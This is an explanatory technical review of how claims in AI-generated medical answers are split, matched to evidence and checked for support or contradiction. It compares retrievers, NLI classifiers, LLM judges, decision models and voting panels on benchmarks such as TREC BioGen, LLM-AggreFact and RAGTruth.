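The usual method of splitting an answer into claims comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure the accuracy of long texts. FActScore divides a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculates the share that a reference source supports. Min and colleagues first tested it on biographies written by ChatGPT, with Wikipedia as the source.

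This share depends on how finely the software splits the text. If the first propranolol claim became two, "Propranolol is a beta-blocker" and "Propranolol is non-selective", the share would rise from one third to one half, even though the answer had not changed. Repeating a claim has a similar effect.

Very short claims lose context, while longer ones still combine several facts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts the population of France at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. A plain triple keeps only the country and the number. A full sentence keeps everything, but if the year is wrong, the whole claim counts as unsupported. TriQua attaches the year and the exclusion to the triple as qualifiers and scores each part separately, so a wrong year would leave two of the three parts supported. It also includes the qualifiers in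 the search query and shows the reader which part failed.

Liu and colleagues compared three splitting methods on 157 of the FActScore biographies, using human judgments as the standard. With their main model, the average error in a biography's score was 0.082 for TriQua, 0.085 for plain triples and 0.090 for full sentences. TriQua also had the smallest error with the other four models, but most of the differences were small. Biographies contain few doses or contraindications, so medical text might show a larger difference. Partial credit is also risky in medicine, where knowing which part of an answer failed matters more for safety than knowing the score. An answer that names the right drug, patient and frequency but gives ten times the right dose would still have most of its parts supported.

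*The Warrant Gap* (2026) handles lost context differently. It uses the parts of a claim to find evidence, then rescores that evidence against the full claim. A passage that matches one part but not the claim as a whole should then get a lower score.

### Splitting helps when each claim has its own evidence

Studies disagree about whether splitting text into claims improves verdicts. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) traced much of the disagreement to the evidence that accompanies each claim. They split complicated rumours from Twitter into claims with the FActScore method. Annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each claim and gave each claim a verdict. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false.

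The table gives the *macro-F1*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (search researchers' term for sensitivity), or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, "true" and "false".

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Split claims, all the evidence repeated for each, human verdicts | 0.587 |
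| Split claims, separate evidence for each, human verdicts | 0.627 |
| Split claims, separate evidence for each, Qwen's verdicts | 0.596 |
| Split claims, all the evidence repeated for each, Qwen's verdicts | 0.434 |
| Split claims, separate evidence for each, no verdicts | 0.549 |

Splitting clearly improved the score, to 0.627, only with both well-matched evidence and correct verdicts on the parts, which no live system has. With Qwen's own verdicts, the score was only slightly higher than for the whole rumour when the evidence was matched, and much worse when it was repeated. On a larger collection of fact-checking claims, splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. The same method made no significant difference on claims about COVID-19.

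These experiments recombined the parts into one verdict on the rumour. A contradiction check can report each claim separately, which avoids errors from recombining them, but it still needs the right passage for each claim.

### The original passages or a fresh search

A system can check a claim against the passages that the answering model received, or it can run a new search for each claim. Using the original passages tests whether the answer is faithful to them and requires no further search, but they may lack the evidence needed to judge the claim. If the retriever found a passage on migraine but missed the asthma warning, the claim about using the drug in mild asthma will be marked "not addressed", even though the drug's label forbids that use.

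A fresh search could find that label. But it checks the answer against a wider literature, which may differ from the guideline the clinic chose. Support from a fresh search should therefore not cancel a contradiction with the original passages. The search can also miss the relevant text or return a study of different patients. It takes longer too, because an answer with ten claims needs at least ten searches.

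González and colleagues check each claim against retrieved passages and a knowledge graph, and report the two kinds of evidence separately. Their system first compares the claim with the passages. It then searches the graph, a database of relations between drugs, genes and diseases that software extracted from papers, patents and clinical trials. If the graph has no matching entry, the system searches for documents that mention both the subject and the object of the claim.

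They tested this on SciFact, a dataset Wadden and colleagues published in 2020 that pairs scientific claims with abstracts of research papers. It labels each claim as supported, refuted or without enough information, which correspond to the three verdicts used here. The knowledge graph supported about 10% of the claims that the abstracts contradicted or did not support. One of these claims, that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of the amino acid homocysteine, is well established, but its paired abstract did not support it.

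A biomedical researcher reviewed 30 examples. When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher took this as a sign that the retriever had missed something. That interpretation is reasonable when the passages do not address the claim. The researcher also found that the abstracts did not substantiate some claims that SciFact labels as supported, so the reference labels contain errors too.

### Why a search for similar text favours agreement

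A claim and its negation use nearly the same words, so their embeddings tend to be close together. A search for "Propranolol is safe in asthma" will return passages about propranolol and asthma, whether they support or contradict the claim. *MOLDCAST* (2026) cites evidence that retrievers match documents by topic more than by stance and rarely separate supporting documents from opposing ones.

Supporting passages can also be easier to find than contradicting ones because they often repeat the claim's terms, while a passage that refutes the claim may use different concepts. In *SIB Text-Mining group at TREC BioGen 2025*, Mottin, Mottaz and colleagues describe a claim of the form "X is due to Y". A paper can contradict it by attributing X to Z without mentioning Y, so a search built from the original claim might miss that paper.

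*Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) reports how well a standard document search found evidence in FEVER, a collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia. The search had an overall recall of 93%, but it made more mistakes in finding refuting evidence (147), which a contradiction check needs, than in finding supporting evidence (82).

Keyword search may handle negation somewhat better than embedding-based search. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested three retrievers on a benchmark that included documents edited to support negated claims. One measure of ranking quality fell by an average of 16.8% for keyword search, compared with 22.3% and 24.5% for two embedding-based retrievers. However, recall, a simpler measure, fell by similar proportions for all three.

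Researchers have also designed searches to find contradictions. *SparseCL* (2024) combines the similarity of two passages' embeddings with a measure of sparsity, which is high when the embeddings differ mainly in a few of their numbers. Passages that score high on both are likely to share a topic but differ on a specific point. The method improved accuracy by more than 30% on contradictions that GPT-4 wrote for the test, which may be easier to find than those in real papers.

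### Two tasks on 26.8 million abstracts

The largest recent test in biomedicine was the BioGen track of the 2025 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation in which research teams try their search systems on the same tasks. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes two tasks, both using 26.8 million PubMed abstracts.

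In Task A, each system received 194 sentences from answers to 40 biomedical questions, with some supporting papers for each sentence. For each sentence, the system had to find up to three more papers that supported it and up to three that contradicted it, with priority for the contradictions. In Task B, systems had to write their own answers to 30 questions, of at most 250 words each, citing up to three papers per sentence.

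Task A is the hardest form of fresh search. Experts had curated the answers, so few sentences were likely to be plainly wrong, and the systems had to search a huge literature for any passages that contradicted the answers.

To counter the bias towards agreement, Mottin and colleagues used software that split each sentence into claims and wrote the opposite of each one, such as "Sleep apnea cannot be prevented by losing weight". It then searched for papers that confirmed the opposite. The two versions of this method had F1 scores of only 2.2% for contradictions. A simpler system from the same group, which ran a keyword search and then an NLI model, scored 4.2%. The systems used different models and search methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching for negations.

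### Separate searches for support and contradiction

*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the better systems for finding contradictions in Task A. The system runs two separate pipelines because contradicting papers are rare compared with supporting ones.

| Stage | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Top 100 abstracts | Top 1,000 abstracts |
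| Filter | Removes papers already cited | Keeps only sentences that match one of 23 negation patterns |
| Judgment | A model trained on PubMed searches ranks the abstracts | An NLI model labels each remaining sentence |
| Output | The three highest-ranked papers | The first three contradictions, in the order of the keyword search |

The keyword search uses a standard formula called BM25, which adds up a score for each query word w found in a document d:

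> score(d) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document. IDF is higher for rarer words, so "propranolol" counts for more than "patients". The constant k limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b controls how much the formula penalises long documents. Sahoo and colleagues set k to 0.9 and b to 0.4. Unlike an embedding, BM25 treats "no" as a separate word that can match exactly.

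The 23 patterns come from NegEx, a method for finding negated symptoms and diseases in hospital notes. They include the phrases "no evidence of" and "absence of". The filter removes every sentence without such a phrase, even if it is relevant.

The TREC organisers supplied no correct answers for development, so Sahoo and colleagues tuned the system on 188 SciFact claims, 124 with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence. They measured the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), which is the average of the claims' scores. A claim scores 1 if the first result is correct, 1/2 if the first correct result is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, or 0 if no result is correct.

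| System | MRR, support | MRR, contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, no filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keyword and embedding search, no filter | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embedding search with 25 negated queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embedding search with the filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keyword search with the filter (final system) | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The most elaborate system had the worst score for contradictions, 0.023. It searched with 25 versions of each query, using phrases such as "fails to show", and ranked documents by a formula that rewarded contradiction and penalised agreement. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the failure partly to embeddings that cannot distinguish a statement from its negation. But embedding search with the filter scored 0.766, while keyword search without it scored only 0.109, so the filter seems to account for most of the gain. The final system scored 0.750, which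 is lower than 0.766 by the equivalent of one claim out of 64.

The test was unlikely to show much difference between the two kinds of search anyway. SciFact has only 5,183 abstracts, so the top 1,000 make up almost a fifth of the collection, and either method would probably include most of the relevant papers. A better reason to choose BM25 was that an embedding index of all of PubMed would have needed far more memory and computing power.

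The ranking formula is another likely cause of the 0.023. In one example, the claim was that expression of the gene ALDH1 is linked to better outcomes in breast cancer, but the abstract linked it to a poor prognosis. The NLI model gave a probability of contradiction of 0.99 when the abstract came before the claim, and a probability of entailment of 1.00 when the order was reversed. Averaging the two directions brought both probabilities to about 0.50, which hid a clear contradiction.

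The amount of text given to the NLI model mattered just as much. The MRR for contradictions was 0.156 when the model judged whole abstracts and 0.750 when it judged one sentence at a time. Most sentences in an abstract describe background and methods, and they can outweigh the one that conflicts with the claim. Whole abstracts worked better for finding support, with an MRR of 0.915 against 0.810 for single sentences, which is another reason to keep the pipelines separate.

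### The official results

The system found far fewer contradictions on the 26.8 million abstracts than one might expect from the SciFact test. An automatic judge based on the Llama 3 family of models labelled every submission to Task A. The table gives three of the 23 sets of results, as percentages.

| System | Precision, contradiction | Recall, contradiction | F1, contradiction | F1, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
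| InfoLab's best for contradictions | 14.1 | 19.4 | 15.7 | 53.4 |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 6.6 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 53.5 |
| Organisers' baseline | 3.4 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 44.3 |

Sahoo's team came second for contradictions, behind InfoLab, which had the four highest-scoring submissions. Even so, about 93% of the papers its system returned as contradictions did not count as contradictions. These scores cannot be compared directly with the SciFact figures, which measure ranking, but they show how much harder the full task was.

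Experts also assessed one submission from each team and the baseline, using 10 questions and 244 abstracts. By their judgment, the baseline was best at finding contradictions, with 8.3% precision and 10% recall. It used keyword search and an NLI model on whole documents, without a negation filter. Sahoo's system had 5.0% precision and 6.7% recall. According to the paper's text, Sahoo's system was one of only three that found any contradictions, but the paper's table shows that five of the eight did.

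These figures are low partly because of how the experts' scores work. A sentence scores 1 for recall if the system found at least one abstract that the experts judged contradictory, and 0 otherwise, so a sentence that no abstract contradicts scores 0 for every system. With only 10 questions, a few papers could change the order of the teams.

Sahoo and colleagues did not have time to include their contradiction pipeline in their Task B submission. GPT-4o wrote the answers using only supporting papers, and the automatic judge rated none of the citations as contradicting their sentences. Experts did not assess that submission, but they assessed an earlier one from the team. The automatic judge had rated 94.4% of its citations as supporting and none as contradicting, while the experts rated 51.7% as supporting and 1.3% as contradicting. Across all the submissions the experts assessed, between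 1.1% and 6.5% of citations contradicted the sentences that cited them.

### Contradictions without a negation word

The filter removes any contradiction that does not use one of its phrases. For example, a source that gives a dose of 40 mg contradicts an answer that gives 80 mg, even without the word "not". A source can also contradict a claim by giving a different cause or age limit, or by using "poor" where the claim has "better". Even a drug label that lists propranolol as "contraindicated" in asthma could fail to match the filter's phrases.

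The filter can miss a contradiction when the negation is in the answer. If an answer states that propranolol does not affect the airways and the source states that it can narrow them, the filter drops the source sentence because it is affirmative, and the NLI model never compares the two. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list cannot cover every way of expressing negation, and they plan to replace it with patterns learned from examples. Learned negation patterns would still miss contradictions that involve no negation, such as conflicting doses.

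A system that checks an answer only against its original passages can often do without such a filter. Ten claims and 16 passages of ten sentences each give 1,600 comparisons, while the same claims and 1,000 abstracts of that length would give 100,000. But besides saving time, the filter probably removed harmless sentences that the NLI model would otherwise have labelled as contradictions. Keyword search scored low without the filter, which suggests that there were many such sentences and that they crowded out the real contradictions.

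## How a checker decides whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim

The checker compares a claim with the passages paired with it and returns a verdict. Checkers differ in how they compare the texts, whether they can distinguish a claim the source contradicts from one the source doesn't address, and how much they cost. A small specialised model can check a thousand claims for about two cents, while a leading general model costs several dollars.

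### NLI classifiers and long documents

The simplest checker is an NLI classifier, a fairly small language model that researchers train on pairs of texts with one of three labels. It takes a source text and a claim, and computes a raw score for each verdict. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

> P(verdict) = e^(score of that verdict) / (sum of e^(score) over the three verdicts)

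If the scores for supported, contradicted and not addressed are 0, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11, and the verdict is "contradicted".

Many of these classifiers work best on a sentence or two, so developers split a long document into pieces, score each piece and combine the scores (*pooling*). A common rule takes the highest support score, since one clear sentence is enough to support a claim, but this rule can miss contradictions. The illustrative probabilities below are for the claim "People with mild asthma can take propranolol safely".

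| Sentence in the source | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol is a non-selective beta-blocker. | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Most people can take propranolol safely. | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Patients with asthma must not take it. | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The highest support score is 0.60, so a checker that pools only the support scores and uses a threshold of 0.5 would accept the claim, despite the contradiction score of 0.96 in the last row. To find contradictions, the checker must also pool the contradiction scores and base its verdict on whichever pooled score is higher.

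When a classifier scores each sentence of a passage separately, every extra sentence adds a chance of a false alarm. If it wrongly reports a contradiction for 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, 160 sentences give about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^160). Scoring sentences separately can also miss a real contradiction. For example, a passage may contradict the claim that propranolol can be used in asthma by stating in one sentence that propranolol is a non-selective beta-blocker and in another that non-selective beta-blockers must not be used in asthma. Neither sentence contradicts the claim on its own.

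### Small models that learn from synthetic errors

SummaC (2022) and AlignScore (2023) are two well-known early checkers. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, argued that such checkers overlook some of the facts in a claim and struggle to combine information from several sentences. Human-labelled examples of these errors were scarce, so they had language models create some:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts.
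2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the new document becomes an example of an unsupported claim.

For the fact "Propranolol can narrow the airways", the two sentences might be "Propranolol is a non-selective beta-blocker" and "Non-selective beta-blockers can narrow the airways". A model has to use both to label the fact correctly. Another method starts from real documents, deletes one sentence at a time and checks which facts the remaining sentences still support.

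The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Tang and colleagues trained it on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 ordinary NLI examples. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten existing datasets with human labels.

| Checker | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (zero-shot version) | 371,000 | 67.9% | About 7 cents |
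| AlignScore | 4,700,000 | 70.4% | About 2 cents |
| MiniCheck | 35,000 | 74.7% | About 2 cents |
| GPT-4 | None specific to the task | 75.3% | About $8 |

MiniCheck performed nearly as well as GPT-4, but it returns only "supported" or "unsupported". Tang and colleagues left out a separate label for contradictions because these were rare in their benchmark. The synthetic errors in the training data come mainly from deleting sentences, so they teach the model to detect missing evidence rather than contradictions. The ordinary NLI examples do include contradictions, but give them the same label as claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. A clinician therefore cannot tell from a MiniCheck flag whether the source forbids a treatment or never mentions it.

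Splitting sentences into facts before checking them did not make the verdicts more accurate overall. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and cost two to four times as much.

Later models kept the approach and improved the data. The company Bespoke Labs trained Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on synthetic examples from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, by the maintainers of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, credits careful data selection for the model's lead over much bigger models at the time. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 77.4% and about 200 milliseconds per check.

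Training on examples of the task can matter more than the size of the model. *SIRIN* (2026) tested checkers on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which people marked content that conflicts with the source or isn't supported by it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such annotations reached an AUROC of 91.8 to 93.5 out of 100, depending on the task. GPT-5.4-mini, without this training, reached 82.0 to 88.8. Much smaller classifiers with similar training reached about 82 on question answering but only around 63 on summaries. A hospital would need many labelled answers of its own to get the same benefit.

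### General language models as judges

A general language model needs no training for the task. It takes a prompt containing the instructions, passages and claim, and outputs its verdict as text. Ji and colleagues publish the prompt they used for GPT-4.1. The prompt requires one of three labels, a probability for each label, a short reason, and quotations of up to 25 words from the passages, which a reader can check against the source in seconds.

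The wording of the prompt affects which passages the model labels as contradicting a claim. Ji and colleagues reserve "contradict" for a passage that "explicitly states the opposite of the claim". A model that took this literally might call the mild-asthma claim "not addressed", because the passage forbids propranolol in asthma without mentioning mild cases.

Developers also have to choose the judge, and overall accuracy is a poor guide. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) chose judges for FACTS Grounding v2, which tests whether long responses stick to a given document, by comparing several models and two prompts with human ratings of 320 responses. The documents include medical, legal and financial texts. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 252 of the responses were grounded, meaning fully supported where support was needed, and 68 were not.

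| Judge | Accuracy | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses caught | F1 on ungrounded responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.9% | 249 of 252 | 10 of 68 | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 75.9% | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 46.2% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 71.6% | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 50.3% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any combination but accepted 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. A judge that accepted every response would have had 78.8% accuracy, higher than either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues chose those two judges because they had the highest macro-F1, which gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. Still, fewer than half of either judge's objections were correct.

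The task is difficult partly because each verdict covers a whole response, which fails if a single claim is ungrounded. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, partly because models tend to favour their own output. Averaging makes the ranking of models fairer but does not make the verdict on any one response more reliable.

A related test in the same suite looks specifically for contradictions in answers to questions about images. The judge compares each answer with facts that people wrote in advance, as well as with the image and common knowledge. It found 78.3% of the contradictions that human raters had marked, and it was correct in 63.4% of the cases where it reported a contradiction. Comparing an answer with a short list of facts is probably easier than comparing it with a long guideline.

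### Decision models

In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text. Examples are Jev from TypeSafe, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity and Nimble from Bespoke Labs. The developer sends the claim and passage as named fields, together with a question, the permitted answers and a criterion for each answer. For the mild-asthma claim, the model might return 0.03 for "supported", 0.91 for "contradicted" and 0.06 for "not addressed". Developers can allow all three answers, but the main published tests allowed only two.

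Decision models cost very little to run. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one such model, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Both authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells RAG systems. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93, 187 times as much. Their balanced accuracies, 73.3% and 73.8%, were statistically indistinguishable. A higher reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 0.3 points, but the prompt told it not to write out its reasoning, which may have limited the benefit.

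The two models made different mistakes. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev approved 46 (23.2%) and GPT-6 Astra approved 28 (14.1%), a share that do Rosario and Atef call the false-verification rate. In medicine, this rate is more relevant than balanced accuracy because each of these claims would reach the reader as if the source supported it.

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast when the task was to find which of 2,675 RAGTruth responses had at least one claim that the source contradicts or doesn't support.

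| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Bad responses missed | Sound responses flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol (general model) | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $0.44 |

Decider and GPT-6 Sol have the same balanced accuracy, but Decider misses five times as many bad responses, while GPT-6 Sol raises nine times as many false alarms. A clinic that wants a person to review every doubtful answer might prefer GPT-6 Sol, and a service that must keep interruptions rare might prefer Decider. Developers should test a decision model before relying on it, because GPT-6 Luna returns decisions but did badly on this task.

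Decider caught 96% of the responses with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. A medical answer whose only error is a reversed warning would be among the harder ones to catch.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the judges could find contradictions within a document, using texts in which researchers had inserted a contradiction. Unlike in comparing a claim with a source, the judge has to find both conflicting statements itself. Jev missed 49% of the contradictions, Decider 45% and GPT-6 Sol 31%. Decider found 91% of those made by adding a sentence, but 32% of those made by replacing one.

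A checker's probabilities measure its certainty about the verdict, and they have some of the same weaknesses as an answering model's confidence. In Liu's tests, the AUROC for separating a decision model's right verdicts from its wrong ones averaged 0.67 to 0.73, and most models were mildly overconfident. GPT-6 Sol, which had to state its own probabilities, made 69% of its errors with a confidence of at least 0.9.

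### When several models vote

A panel combines several models' verdicts on the same claim. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time and takes three times as many model calls as using one model.

Real panels fall between these cases, and a weak member can make a panel worse than its best model. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote of the three best decision models scored lower than the best model alone. Two of the models had balanced accuracies above 82%, but the third scored 75.8%, and its vote decided every disagreement between the other two. Asking the third model only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts for about half the cost. Passing only the strongest model's least certain verdicts to another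 model did better than voting.

A system can also learn how much weight to give each judge. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, which learns these weights for a panel of ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. Across eight benchmarks, RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a leading model and cost roughly one sixty-fourth as much.

### MedRAGChecker

Ji and colleagues designed their panel for medical answers, and it returns all three verdicts. They first had GPT-4.1 label a large set of claims against retrieved passages, then trained four open biomedical models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to reproduce those labels (*distillation*). The finished checker therefore runs without GPT-4.1.

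The four models are good at different verdicts, and the panel weights them accordingly. For each verdict, a model's weight is its F1 on that verdict divided by the sum of all four models' F1 scores on it:

> weight(m, y) = F1(m, y) / Σ F1(all models, y)

> score(y) = Σ weight(m, y) × P(y according to model m)

The checker chooses the verdict with the highest score. The F1 scores used for the weights come from development data. The table shows the published scores, as percentages, measured against GPT-4.1's labels.

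| Checker | Supported | Not addressed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 40.1 | 94.9 | 42.4 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 50.3 | 94.5 | 27.3 |
| Meditron3-8B | 46.3 | 92.9 | 23.4 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 34.1 | 97.2 | 53.1 |
| Panel | 52.8 | 95.0 | 41.3 |

The published scores would give the four models weights of 0.29, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.36 for "contradicted". If the models estimated contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, the panel's weighted score would be 0.57, compared with a plain average of 0.50.

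The panel agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims, more than any single model, but this figure is a poor measure of how well it detects contradictions. Every checker scored above 92% on "not addressed", which was probably by far the most common label. For contradictions, the panel's F1 was only 41.3%, lower than those of PMC-LLaMA and Med-Qwen2 alone, possibly because the weighting reduces the influence of the weaker models without removing it. If precision and recall were equal, the panel would miss 59% of the contradictions, and 59% of its contradiction flags would be wrong. Ji and colleagues' table does not support their claim that the panel made detection of contradictions more robust. The table is also inconsistent, because its macro-F1 values do not match the averages of the three scores.

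### Adding a knowledge graph

The panel relies on text alone, and a passage can appear to support a dangerous claim. To catch such cases, Ji and colleagues also compare claims with the public Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph. The system looks for the claim's subject, relation and object in the graph. A method called TransE represents each of them as a list of numbers and measures how far subject plus relation is from object:

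> d = ‖subject + relation − object‖

> plausibility = σ(−d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A distance can't be negative, so this plausibility never exceeds 0.5, even for a perfect match. Ji and colleagues found that the raw graph scores cluster in a narrow range and that stretching them to span 0 to 1 made the results more stable. The final graph score is a weighted average of the plausibility and a measure of how well the claim's wording matches the graph entry.

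The system then combines the panel's probability of support with the graph score. It first converts both to log-odds with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

> P* = σ(β × logit(text) + (1 − β) × logit(graph))

The weight β sets how much the text score counts relative to the graph score. Suppose the text score is 0.8, the graph score is 0.2 and β is 0.7. The two logits are 1.386 and −1.386, so the weighted sum is 0.7 × 1.386 − 0.3 × 1.386 = 0.554, and P* = σ(0.554) ≈ 0.64. The graph score lowers the support from 0.8 to 0.64, which is still above 0.5.

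An ordinary weighted average would give nearly the same result, 0.62. The methods differ more when one score is extreme. With a text score of 0.99 and the same graph score, the formula gives 0.94 and the ordinary average gives 0.75, so a graph entry can't easily overturn a near-certain text verdict. Ji and colleagues illustrate the formula's purpose with a claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in these children, yet the text checker rates the claim's support at 0.93. The graph lowers the score to 0.20. This is not a real calculation, because the example uses a graph score of −0.70, which the published formula cannot accept.

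The graph changes only the score for "supported". If it lowers that score enough, the system picks whichever of the other two verdicts already had more backing from the text, so the graph does not itself supply evidence of a contradiction. When the system finds no matching entry in the graph, it uses the text alone. In a human check of 100 matched claims, the system had identified the right subject in 78%, the right object in 76% and the right relation in 89%.

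People also judged claims whose verdict had changed because of the graph. They agreed with the combined verdict in 69.8% of these cases and with the text-only verdict in 63.4%. This is the best evidence that the graph helps, although it covers only claims that the graph could match.

### How much depends on GPT-4.1's labels

Most of the other results depend on GPT-4.1's labels, so they measure how closely the panel's labels match GPT-4.1's. Ji and colleagues tested how closely GPT-4o agreed with GPT-4.1 on answers to four sets of medical questions. The last two columns show the share of claims that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each labelled "contradicted", given as a range across four answering models.

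| Questions | Agreement | Kappa | Contradicted, GPT-4.1 | Contradicted, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, from research abstracts | 96.2% | 0.84 | 3.3–29.6% | 1.0–29.5% |
| MedQuAD, from US health websites | 91.9% | 0.74 | 4.9–9.4% | 6.0–8.5% |
| LiveQA, from the public | 68.9% | 0.53 | 12.6–45.2% | 0.0–22.4% |
| MedRedQA, from Reddit | 32.1% | 0.13 | 48.0–75.0% | 4.5–6.0% |

The choice of model made little difference on questions from research abstracts, but on questions from Reddit, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o agreed on fewer than a third of the claims, and GPT-4.1 labeled about ten times as many claims as contradictory. The complete MedRAGChecker system was trained on GPT-4.1's labels, but its contradiction rates on the Reddit dataset, 6.4% to 9.5%, were much closer to GPT-4o's. Without human labels, nobody can tell which rate is right. Ji and colleagues advise caution with the absolute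 figures for this dataset, whose questions are the closest to how patients write about their own symptoms.

### The state of the art on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem because people labeled its claims. The current version has 29,320 test claims in 11 datasets, and more than half of the claims come from RAGTruth. The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the results, so the 358 claims in WiCE, a set drawn from Wikipedia, count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth.

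The best score in November 2026 was 79.51%, which Hobbs and Hinson reported for GauntletScore, a panel that their company sells. The leading decision model, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%, and four other decision models scored between 78.5% and 79.0%. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so the ranking of these systems means little.

Progress on the benchmark has been slow. On the ten datasets in the original version, GauntletScore averages 78.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 in 2024. On ExpertQA, which contains experts' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and the best systems now score about 60%. General models improved a lot over the same period, so ambiguous claims or faulty labels may account for some of the remaining errors.

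A high score on LLM-AggreFact does not show that a checker finds medical contradictions. The benchmark labels every claim either supported or unsupported, and its creators described contradictions as rare. If one in ten unsupported claims were a contradiction, a checker that missed every contradiction but made no other mistakes would still have a balanced accuracy of 95%. Most of the material is also not medical. It includes news summaries, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia articles and answers to general web queries, with some text on science and healthcare.

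### Two readers must agree on a contradiction

GauntletScore puts questions about each part of a claim to models that Hobbs and Hinson call readers. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a more expensive general model. The system starts with even odds that the claim is supported and updates them with each answer:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the answer would be if the claim were supported than if it were not. Illustrative ratios of 4 and 3 raise even odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. The system caps each ratio so that no single answer can decide the result, and it counts evidence from the same origin only once. Hobbs and Hinson keep the actual values secret.

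The system applies a stricter test to contradictions, counting one only if two readers agree on it. This prevents a single overcautious model from rejecting a sound claim, but it also discards any real contradiction that only one reader detects. The system also doesn't send reader C any claim that A and B both confidently find supported. This happened with 5,911 of the test claims, 74 of which were unsupported.

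The table compares GauntletScore with Readers A and B on the full test set. The percentages are averages over the 11 datasets.

| System | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Reader B | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

GauntletScore is stricter than Readers A and B, mainly because it also uses Reader C. It scores less than two points higher than Reader A, but the two would give very different results in use. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, Reader A would catch 33 of the 50 and wrongly flag 104 supported claims, while GauntletScore would catch 39 and wrongly flag 172.

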